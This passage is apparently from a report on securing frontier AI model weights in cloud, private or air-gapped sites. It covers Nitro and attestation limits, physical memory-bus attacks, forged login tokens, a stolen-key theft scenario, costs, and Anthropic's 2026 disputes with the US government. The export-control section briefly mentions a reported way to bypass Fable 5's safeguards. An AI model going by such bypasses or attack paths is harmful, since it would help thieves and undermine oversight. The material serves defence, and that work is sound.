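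NCC's review was narrower than AWS's publicity suggests. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026), an Amazon vice president, told an industry conference that NCC had affirmed "all Nitro System security claims". But NCC's reviewers, Redford and Kuan, relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents. They did no practical testing and could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. They also excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, and physical security. Their review is good evidence that AWS did not design a back door for its staff, but weak evidence that the finished system has no exploitable flaws.

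AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one part of the system. Wilson describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, launched in 2026 with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that one virtual machine cannot read or alter another's data without authorisation. This would be valuable in a region the lab shares with other customers, but it does not establish who may replace the software or open the server.

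#### What "zero operator access" leaves out

AWS makes the same promise about the accelerators in its AI Factories, which use the seventh version of Nitro. Wheatley reports that this version is meant to ensure "zero operator access" to the data. NCC cannot have reviewed it with current GPUs, because AWS and Nvidia were still developing their joint design for Blackwell chips a year after NCC's report (Rama, 2024). A lab should ask who has since tested this version with those GPUs.

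The promise also depends on software that AWS can change. AWS can replace the Nitro Cards' firmware and the entire hypervisor while customers' virtual machines keep running, and customers would barely notice. AWS needs this ability to fix security flaws quickly, but a malicious update could remove the restrictions on staff or copy the storage keys that the cards hold unencrypted in their own memory.

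Redford and Kuan found that AWS's procedures would stop a rogue developer or operator from adding unauthorised functions. The design also forbids special versions for a single machine, so it would be difficult to attack one customer with a secret update. However, they gave no assurance about later changes that AWS might choose or be forced to make. A lab still has to trust AWS as a company, though it has less reason to worry about individual employees.

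Physical access is a separate problem. *Nitro System security in context* describes the guards and controlled entrances AWS relies on to keep people away from the servers. To verify these protections, the lab would have to inspect them itself or find an assessor who had.

Nitro also does not stop a thief who poses as the customer. For example, AWS lets customers open a serial console, a direct text connection for repairing a virtual machine that will not start properly. A thief with a forged administrator's token might be able to open one too. The lab should disable the serial console on any machine that handles weights and prevent its own administrators from logging in to those machines.

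### Making machines prove what they are running

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory, and attestation lets a customer check a machine before trusting it with secrets. A lab could use attestation to control who gets the key to its weights:

1. The lab builds a machine image, a file containing the operating system and the program that runs the model. It calculates a hash of the image, a short value that changes if anything in the image changes.
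2. When a server starts from that image, its security hardware measures the software as it loads.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the lab's own.
5. If they match, the key service releases the data key to that machine.

AWS (2025) made this available for its ordinary virtual machines in September 2025. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists machines with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so labs can use it on recent AI hardware.

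AWS's own key service is normally the verifier. AWS tells customers to add a rule to a key's access policy so that only machines with the right measurements can use the key. A thief who sent a forged token from an ordinary laptop would fail because the laptop could not produce the report. But the policy is a setting in AWS's cloud, so a thief posing as the lab's chief administrator could probably delete the rule and try again.

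A lab can prevent this by running the verifier on its own site, beside its key module, and requiring two employees to approve any change to the rules. The lab would then no longer depend on AWS's login system, but it would still depend on AWS's hardware and signing keys, because that hardware signs the report.

Attestation also covers only the machine's state at startup, according to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*. If a hacker later exploits a flaw in the running program, the original report will still look correct. A lasting change to the software would show up after the next restart, so the lab should restart its machines regularly. It should also keep the image as small as possible. Staff should practise checking the reports, since 84% of respondents to an industry survey cited by VentureBeat had difficulty with this.

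#### What accelerators still lack

A server's attestation report may not cover its accelerators, which hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to prove its own identity and firmware to a remote verifier without relying on the server around it. Accelerators that work together should also check each other directly before exchanging data.

Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection may be able to weaken the GPU's too. The SL5 draft also notes that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

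Current chips also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks. For example, a lab might approve one operation that copies data within the accelerator and another that sends results out. Each is harmless in normal use, but an attacker could run them in an order that sends out the weights. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, addresses this by checking the sequence of tasks as well as each task, and it does not rely on the host processor. Alternatively, the lab could merge many small operations into a few larger programs and verify each program as a whole. This would be more work for its engineers, but they would not have to wait for a chip maker.

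Newer hardware closes one of the gaps. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections between all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack, according to VentureBeat, so someone who tapped those connections would get only encrypted data. The CPUs still seem to be part of the protected system, so the lab should ask Nvidia what would happen to the weights if an attacker broke into one.

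#### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

Physical attacks can extract secret keys from confidential computing systems. In *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, computer scientists from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recovered keys from both Intel's and AMD's systems by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory and studying the traffic.

Some of those keys sign attestation reports. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker who has them can also bypass Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI programs without confidential computing. If this happened to a lab, the verifier would receive a validly signed report and release the key to a machine whose memory the attacker could read. In 2026 the researchers presented further evidence that protecting the signing keys would not be enough, because an attacker could still extract other data from memory.

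AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the company plans no mitigation for this attack, because its product was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position, as it did on similar attacks against older memory. Nitro restricts operators in a different way, but NCC did not assess it against an attacker with physical access.

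These attacks require opening a server, so a remote hacker would need help from someone on site. A bribed technician might provide it, and the SL5 draft assumes an attacker who would try bribery. Confidential computing therefore cannot replace locks, cameras and two-person rules in the server room. The lab could also record the identity of every chip when it is installed and accept reports only from those chips. That would exclude a machine that an attacker bought and tampered with elsewhere, but not one of the lab's own machines that had been tampered with.

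### Questions about the login system

A lab can hold its own encryption keys, but the provider normally keeps the key that signs login tokens. The lab can at most find out how well the provider protects that key. The questions in the table come from the main recommendations the Cyber Safety Review Board made after the 2023 theft.

| Protection | Question for the provider | Answer that should worry the lab |
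|---|---|---|
| Stateful tokens, which the provider records as it issues them | Would you reject a correctly signed token that you never issued? | "A valid signature is enough." |
| Automatic key rotation | How often do this region's signing keys change, and who gets an alert if one does not? | "An engineer changes them when necessary." |
| Per-customer keys | If someone stole one signing key, whose data could they reach? | "Every customer's in the region." |
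| Bound tokens, tied to one request or session | Could someone copy a token and use it on another machine? | "Yes, until it expires." |
| Isolated key storage | Has a signing key ever left protected storage, even in crash data? | "Only for debugging." |
| Common checking software | Do all your services check tokens with the same code? | "Each team writes its own." |
| Forensic logs | Which records would reveal the theft of a key, and how long do you keep them? | "We keep logs for 30 days." |
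| Access logs for customers | Do our logs show when your own staff or systems read our data? | "Those records are internal." |
| Disclosure of flaws | Will you tell us about a flaw that you have already fixed? | "Only if you need to do something." |

The Board gives some figures for judging the answers. It suggests changing keys about once a month. It says providers should keep records of access to a signing key while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and perhaps ten years for the most valuable records. They should also give customers six months of access logs at no extra charge.

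Stateful tokens and per-customer keys matter most if a signing key is stolen. Bound tokens stop a thief from doing what Storm-0558 did in 2021, reusing a token copied from an engineer's laptop, but someone with the signing key can probably create new tokens bound to their own machine. Stateful tokens don't work for third-party services that rely on the provider's logins, because those services cannot check the provider's database. The lab should ask which services in the region lack this protection and avoid them.

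Some providers also put secret details in their tokens to help them recognise forgeries. The Board considers this useful for detection, but an attacker might discover the details and copy them. A provider has good reason not to explain how its check works, so the lab should just ask whether one exists and when somebody last tested it.

Written answers are hard to verify, so the lab could ask the provider to forge a token in a test copy of the region and show which services reject it and which alarms go off. An outside tester would struggle to do this alone. CISA, for example, could not forge a token when it tried to recreate the 2023 attack, because it lacked the stolen key. The provider has its own keys, so it would not face this obstacle.

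### Approvals, logs and the contract

The lab can easily control changes to its own machine images, because each new version produces a new measurement, which the verifier will reject until two employees add it to the approved list. The provider's firmware is harder to control. Few customers could find a back door in it, and if the design forbids customer-specific versions, one customer might not be able to postpone an update that all the others receive.

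A private site could receive firmware updates on its own timetable. The contract could require the provider to announce each firmware release, supply its hash and run it for other customers for a few weeks before installing it at the lab's site. The hash would let the lab confirm that it had received the same firmware as everyone else. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, with approval from a named engineer at the lab.

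The lab should store the logs from its key module and proxy on a machine that the provider cannot reach. Each day the lab can compare them with the provider's logs and with its list of approved jobs. If the module released a key at 3 a.m. and no approved job was starting, the lab should investigate immediately. An intruder who erased the provider's logs would leave a mismatch with the lab's logs.

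To enforce its two-person rule for access to weights, the SL5 draft suggests either splitting a cryptographic secret between two people or using software that waits for both approvals. The NIST guidance it builds on recommends rotating the duty so that the same two people are not always paired.

In a large cluster where machines fail every day, nobody could approve each restart by hand. Two employees could approve a whole job, specifying the image, the machines and an end date. The module would then release keys for restarts within those limits. Copying the weights to a drive would need approval every time.

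The contract should let the lab's own assessors test the parts of Nitro that NCC left out, or the equivalent parts of another provider's system. A provider may not want to hand over confidential designs, but AWS let NCC's reviewers read internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies.

Wilson says that AWS has written its limits on operator access into its service terms, making them legally binding. This gives AWS a financial reason to honor them. If AWS broke the terms and a foreign government obtained the lab's weights as a result, the lab could sue AWS, but no court could make that government return the weights.

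The provider's duty to report incidents should extend beyond the region, because a break-in at its offices or in its commercial cloud matters to the lab if it exposes shared code, signing keys or the accounts of staff who support the region. The Board wants providers to tell customers both what is known about an incident and what is not yet known, and to correct mistakes promptly. In 2023, legal and contractual limits kept Microsoft from giving the government some details about victims without the victims' consent. The lab could consent in advance so that investigators at the FBI and CISA could start work at once.

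### Replaying a stolen signing key

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the signing key of an isolated region's own identity system. This is a more serious theft than the one in 2023, because a key from the provider's commercial cloud should not work in the region. The thieves have also infected a computer in the lab's office, which has a link to the region. They want the one-terabyte, trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples.

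Without any of these measures, the lab loses the model in one night. The thieves forge a token in a senior researcher's name and request the file. The storage service accepts the token, decrypts the weights and sends them to the infected computer. The transfer takes a little over two hours on a 1-gigabit link. If the provider keeps poor logs, the lab may never find out.

**With some of these measures**, the lab slows the thieves down. Suppose it keeps a root key in its own module, runs its models on Nitro and has an attestation rule in the provider's key policy. Nitro does not help because the thieves are posing as a customer, and the module does not help because their request carries an approved researcher's name. The attestation rule blocks the first attempt, since the office computer cannot produce the right report. The thieves then forge a second token in the chief administrator's name,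 delete the rule and gain access to the weights. The lab's log now contains evidence of the theft, but someone would have to read it within about two hours to interrupt the copying.

**With all of them**, the thieves face several barriers:

1. The provider looks up the forged token in its database, finds that it never issued it, and rejects it. If this check works everywhere, the attack ends here and sets off an alarm.
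2. Suppose one storage service skips the check. The thieves can download the file, but the lab encrypted it before uploading it, so they cannot read it.
3. They ask the lab's module for the data key. It ignores the provider's tokens and requires a report from one of the lab's registered machines, as well as a job approved with two employees' cards. The thieves have neither, so they do not get the key.

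The third barrier is the most important because it holds even if the provider's whole login system fails. The thieves could still use the signing key to do other damage, such as deleting the encrypted weights or shutting down the lab's machines, so the lab would need an offline backup to recover. The lab should also require its own login cards to query the model, to guard against distillation.

A more capable attacker might combine the stolen key with a malicious firmware update or a bribed technician, wait until the lab started an approved job, and read the weights from memory. Encryption keys and approvals would no longer help, because the lab would already have decrypted the weights for the job. The main remaining barrier to sending the weights out over the network would be the hardware cap on outbound data, which could delay the attacker long enough for the lab to notice. The cap would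 not stop a technician from walking out with the weights on a drive, so the lab would also need to search people as they leave.

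## Choosing between a government region, a provider-run private site and the lab's own air gap

A lab can keep its weights in a government region, at a private site run by a provider, or behind its own air gap. It can hold its own keys and search people at the door in all three cases. Published figures help only a little in choosing between them, because nobody seems to have disclosed what providers charge for a classified region or what an air-gapped training site costs. Anthropic's two disputes with the US government in 2026 are more informative about the risk that a lab quickly loses access to a system or even to its own model.

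### What each option costs

The most useful published figure comes from Amazon, which announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The money will pay for the 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity in its government regions. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, or $3.8 billion for a 100-megawatt site. A lab can use this as a rough estimate for its own site, which would need similar chips, power equipment and cooling. The estimate could be too high, because $50 billion is an upper limit and may cover services the lab would not need. It could also be too low, because the lab would buy fewer chips than Amazon and would have to pay for shielded racks, guards and vetting.

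Renting is harder to price. Amazon's announcement gives no prices, and there seems to be no public figure for how much more a server costs in a classified region than in a commercial one. Prices for private sites do not seem to be public either. A list price for AWS's classified regions would be of limited use, because AWS gives large discounts. Besides the credits it offers contractors, it announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies in June 2026, according to Defense One.

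Contract values give a rough sense of scale. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, enough to build about 5 megawatts of capacity at Amazon's rate. Constellation Research's *AWS to invest $50 billion for US govt HPC, AI infrastructure* puts OpenAI's deal to rent computing from AWS at $38 billion, or 190 times as much. A government contract could therefore pay for running a model for an agency, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of moving a lab's research into isolation.

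Isolation also makes idle machines more expensive. A lab in a commercial cloud can rent extra servers for a few weeks. At an isolated site, nobody can rent spare machines to outside customers, so the lab pays all year for the capacity it needs in its busiest week. A provider would probably want a long contract for the same reason.

### Time, chips and the pace of research

A lab without a facility clearance should allow about a year and a half to get one. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This is only one case, but a lab that applied today and waited as long would get its clearance in mid-2028. It would still need a suitable contract.

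A private site needs no clearance if the lab does only its own work there. How long the site takes to set up depends mostly on finding a building with enough power, and no provider seems to have published a schedule for an isolated site big enough to train a frontier model. A lab building its own air gap also has to find such a building, and it must recruit and train the operators. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is realistic only if the building, hardware and staff are ready beforehand. A lab could put up a suitable building now, run it as an ordinary secure data centre and disconnect it later, but it would have to assume that thieves might already have copied any model it trained there before disconnecting.

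Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts would be spread over three groups of regions, and the company hasn't disclosed how much each will get. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the full amount could run about 650,000 of them. Amazon was due to break ground in 2026, and the announcement gives no completion date. Agencies will also expect priority over labs in using the capacity.

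At a private site or its own air gap, a lab can install as many accelerators as it can buy and power, but its choice of chips may be limited. Amazon supplies its Trainium chips as part of its cloud, so a lab whose training software is written for them would probably need AWS's cooperation, or months of rewriting, before it could work at a site without AWS.

Research would probably be slowest in a government region because of its citizenship rule and its tie to classified contracts, though no public measurements compare the pace of research across the three options. The other two let the lab set its own rules. A provider can supply working storage and scheduling software on the first day. A lab building its own air gap would have to assemble these itself, but its engineers could then change their tools without asking anybody.

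| | Government region | Provider-run private site | Lab's own air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Rent; no public price or premium | Rent; no public price | Roughly $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts at Amazon's rate |
| Time to start | Perhaps 18 months for a clearance, plus a contract | No public schedule for a large isolated site | No public schedule; the lab must also train operators |
| Accelerators | A share of 1.3 planned gigawatts | Whatever the provider can deliver and the building can power | Whatever the lab can buy and power |
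| Research | Cleared US citizens, on work tied to a contract | The lab's own staff, with the provider's tools | The lab's own staff and tools |
| Who can cut the lab off | The sponsoring agency, the clearance authorities or the provider | The provider, perhaps under government pressure | Power and hardware suppliers; the government, by a legal order |

### Borrowed experience and shared weaknesses

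The best argument for relying on a cloud provider is that its operators have run air-gapped sites before. AWS has run a Top Secret region since 2014, so its staff have had years to learn how updates fail without internet access and how people try to get around inconvenient rules there. A lab running its first air gap would make beginners' mistakes while guarding its most valuable file. The provider also has accredited buildings and cleared staff.

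State help is harder for a lab to get by itself. Thiergart and colleagues think labs may need government help to vet people well enough for SL5. That help could come through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. A lab enters a government region through a classified contract, so it would get some of this help along with the computers.

A weakness at one provider could expose several labs at once. AWS supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, and CoreWeave rents GPUs to the biggest AI labs, as Constantin reported. Even if each lab had its own private site, the sites would probably share firmware, a design and perhaps a maintenance team. Constantin also noted that a handful of giant customers account for much of CoreWeave's commercial business. If one of them left, CoreWeave might have less money to spend on the others' security.

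The provider may also be both an investor in the lab and a competitor. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three develop models that compete with those labs' models. In announcing its government capacity, Amazon offered agencies its own Nova models alongside Claude. An investment gives the provider a financial reason to keep the weights safe, but running the site lets it see a competitor's usage records and may let it decide whose chips arrive first. The contract could bar the provider from sharing those records with its model developers and set penalties for late deliveries, but the lab would have trouble proving a breach.

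### Dependence on the government

A lab in a government region depends on the government's goodwill as well as its security. In 2026, in two separate disputes that were not about stolen weights, the US government excluded Anthropic from defence work and restricted who could use two of its models.

#### The supply-chain designation

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its models without the limits.

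Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. It also accused the company of wanting a say in operational decisions and of becoming hostile in the press. Anthropic answered that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is in use on the department's systems. It said the model does not change by itself, and that cloud providers and the department test each new version before anyone relies on it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told an appeals court it had no "kill switch".

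Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then, government lawyers had largely dropped the claim about secret access and relied on a loss of trust. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security work.

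The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority decided it does not, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" as skilful control and "deny" as declining to allow something. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress meant the law for deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce contract limits that the department found unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

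On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

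#### What it would mean for weights in a government region

A designated lab would probably have to leave the region, because its place there depends on classified work. The Pentagon cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. The lab might have 180 days to leave or lose access within hours, as happened to Claude at several civilian agencies. It could not count on a court to give it more time. Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the appeals court refused to do so in April and took 200 days to decide the case.

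The government might also want to keep the weights. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the changeover, and Hegseth had already raised the Defense Production Act. An agency that relied on a model in its own region could keep running it during a legal dispute, and the lab would have no technical way to stop the agency.

A lab could get such an off switch by holding the encryption keys, as the previous section recommends. But if an agency depends on the model, a lab that can withhold a key can also "deny" the agency its use, in the majority's sense of the word. The same measure that protects weights from a dishonest provider might therefore help the Pentagon argue that the lab is a supply-chain risk. The lab can largely avoid this by keeping two separate copies, giving up the off switch for the agency's copy and holding the keys only to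 models that no agency uses.

A private site would also have been at some risk. Hegseth's announcement barred everyone who does business with the US military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all do such business, so the ban, read literally, would have stopped them from running a private site for Anthropic or renting it an ordinary server. Lin blocked the ban after about four weeks and later ruled that Hegseth had no legal power to impose it. The September ruling rests on a different law and lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of defence work. A lab with its own air gap could have kept using its existing machines, though it might have struggled to buy more.

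#### The export-control order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*, described it as an instruction to limit foreign access, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

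The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method find a few minor, known software flaws, and argued that other public models could find them without a bypass. The only detailed account comes from Anthropic, so it is hard to judge how strong the government's case was. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

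An order like this applies to a model wherever it is, so a lab could not avoid it by running the model on its own premises. A government region would have been disrupted least, because Secret clouds already admit only US citizens. At its own air gap, a lab with many foreign researchers would have had to send them home for nearly three weeks. But it would have known who every user was, so it could have let the others continue instead of switching the model off for everyone. At a private site, the lab would presumably have had to check the provider's staff as well.

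A government region would therefore have been the worst place for a lab's weights during the February dispute, but probably the least disrupted during the June dispute.

### Comparing the risks of theft

A lab can compare the sites by estimating the yearly chance of theft at each. If *a* is the chance of a theft through the lab's own people and systems, and *b* is the chance of one through the provider's, the chance of at least one theft is one minus the chance of avoiding both, or 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The percentages below are invented because nobody has reliable ones.

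Suppose a lab's own air gap has a 4% risk each year. In a region, experienced operators and accredited buildings halve the lab-side risk to 2%, but the provider adds a 1% risk of its own. The total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%, so the region is safer. It stops being safer if the provider's own risk passes about 2%, because the provider then adds more risk than it removes.

| Assumption | Own air gap | Region |
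|---|---|---|
| One year, provider's risk 1% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| One year, provider's risk 3% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Five years, provider's risk 1% | 18.5% | 14.0% |
| One year, provider's risk 1%, with a less protected copy elsewhere at 10% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

The less protected copy again matters far more than the choice of site. Removing it lowers the total by almost ten percentage points, while moving from the air gap to the region lowers it by less than one.

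The break-even point is probably the most useful part of the calculation, because the lab only has to decide whether the provider's risk is smaller than the improvement the provider brings, not put an exact figure on that risk. If the provider refuses to answer questions about its signing keys or to let the lab's assessor in, the lab has little reason to assume the risk is smaller.

#### When the risks are not independent

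The formula assumes that a theft through one route is no more likely in a year when the other is breached, which is often wrong. A state that makes the lab its top priority will target staff at both the lab and the provider in the same year, and one flaw in shared software could expose both the region and a commercial copy.

The mistake is small for the totals above. The region's total would be 2% if its two routes always failed together and 3% if they never did, so the true figure must lie between these. The formula gives 2.98%.

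The assumption of independence matters much more when a thief has to defeat every defence. Suppose stealing the weights requires both forging a login, which has a 2% chance of success, and bribing a technician, which has a 1% chance. If the two are independent, the thief has a 0.02% chance of doing both. If the bribed technician can also forge the login, the chance could be as high as 1%, which is 50 times as high. A lab should therefore check whether two defences depend on the same person, key or supplier before it multiplies the chances of defeating each one.

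The risk also changes when several labs use one provider. If two labs each have their own air gap and a 4% risk of losing their weights in a given year, there is a 7.8% chance that at least one loses them that year and a 0.16% chance that both do. If both labs move into regions run by the same provider, and any failure at the provider exposes both, the chance that at least one loses its weights falls to 4.9%, but the chance that both do rises to about 1%, more than six times as high.

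A single lab might reasonably accept this, since its own risk has gone down. A government that wants at least one leading lab to keep its weights secret might prefer the labs to use different providers. It could encourage this by also offering clearances and threat intelligence to labs with their own sites, so that labs would not have to share a provider to get them.

### Choosing for three kinds of work

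The right site depends on what the lab wants to do with the model. A lab may well use more than one, since it doesn't have to keep an agency's copy and its own research in the same place.

#### Serving a government customer

A government region is the natural choice here, because the agency can supply the sponsor and the classified contract. If the lab already sells the model to the public, another well-guarded copy adds little risk of theft. If the model is stronger than anything the lab sells, the lab should consider supplying a weaker one, because supplying the stronger one would give the provider's operators, and perhaps the agency's, access to the lab's most valuable weights.

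The contract should also settle who controls the model, including any limits on its use and what happens to the copy if the two sides fall out. After the September ruling, a lab that insists on limits should be prepared for the Pentagon to treat a later disagreement as a supply-chain risk. It should not let its other work depend on the agency, and it should keep its research models out of the region.

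#### Running a highly capable model internally

A provider-run private site is worth considering first, because it could be ready sooner than an air gap the lab builds alone. The lab could decide in this order:

1. Find out whether any less protected copies of the model exist. If they do, destroy them or accept that a new site will protect mainly the next model.
2. Ask the provider to run the site with no connection to its other services, and to let the lab install its own limiter on outbound data. If it refuses, rule it out.
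3. Ask for the key protection and inspection rights described in the previous section, and estimate the provider's risk from its answers.
4. Compare that risk with the improvement the provider's experience would bring. If the provider adds more than it removes, build an air gap.
5. Check who could stop the work, and how soon the lab could resume it elsewhere.

The lab could make the last step easier by owning or leasing the building and the power connection in its own name. If it also had the right to buy the machines, it could replace the provider's staff with its own after a dispute without moving the weights. Oracle lets customers choose who operates an isolated region, so a lab might start with Oracle's staff and have its own people work beside them until the lab's team could take over.

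#### Training the next model

Training needs a site built for one customer, so a lab can't use a shared government region unless an agency sponsors a much smaller job. That leaves a provider-run private site or the lab's own air gap, and the lab should first consider when each could be ready. If neither can be ready before the next training run, the lab should plan to use the new site for the following model, because moving a half-trained model there would leave earlier copies exposed.

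Relying on a provider is riskier for training than for inference. A training run lasts for months, needs constant repairs and produces many copies of the weights, so outside technicians would have many more opportunities to do harm. The lab would also lose more if somebody cut it off halfway through. These are good reasons for the lab to prefer its own air gap, provided both sites could be ready in time and it can hire people who have run a large cluster before. A lab that cannot hire them would probably be safer with an experienced provider in a building that the lab controls.

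### Planning the exit

A lab needs an exit plan before it moves in. A one-terabyte model fits on a single encrypted drive, but the lab would have to leave the cluster behind. In a government region, it may not be able to take the drive either, because officials have to approve transfers out of a classified system and may be slow to do so during a dispute.

The lab should therefore keep an encrypted master copy in its own vault from the start and hold the key somewhere else. If it trains or alters a model in the region, it should agree in advance how often it may take out a new backup and who will approve each one. When it leaves, it can destroy the keys to the copies that stay behind, except those for any copy the contract lets an agency keep.

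The lab also needs somewhere to run the model. Five accelerators can hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, so a single rack at a second isolated site could keep it running for a small team. That would be enough for the most urgent research and for testing the backup. Training would have to stop until the lab found another large site, which could take years.

The contract should require the provider to give the lab at least 180 days' notice before leaving and to keep running the site during that time, and it should set a price for the hardware. The provider may want an exception for government orders, in which case the lab should plan for the provider to leave without notice. The lab should also keep an up-to-date list of every user's nationality, and have enough US citizens on each essential team to continue for a few weeks without the others.

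Finally, the lab should rehearse losing access to its main site. Once a year, it could cut a team off without warning, restore the model from the vault and time how long the team takes to get back to work. If that takes three weeks, the lab has to decide whether it can accept the delay or needs to buy a second rack and rehearse again.
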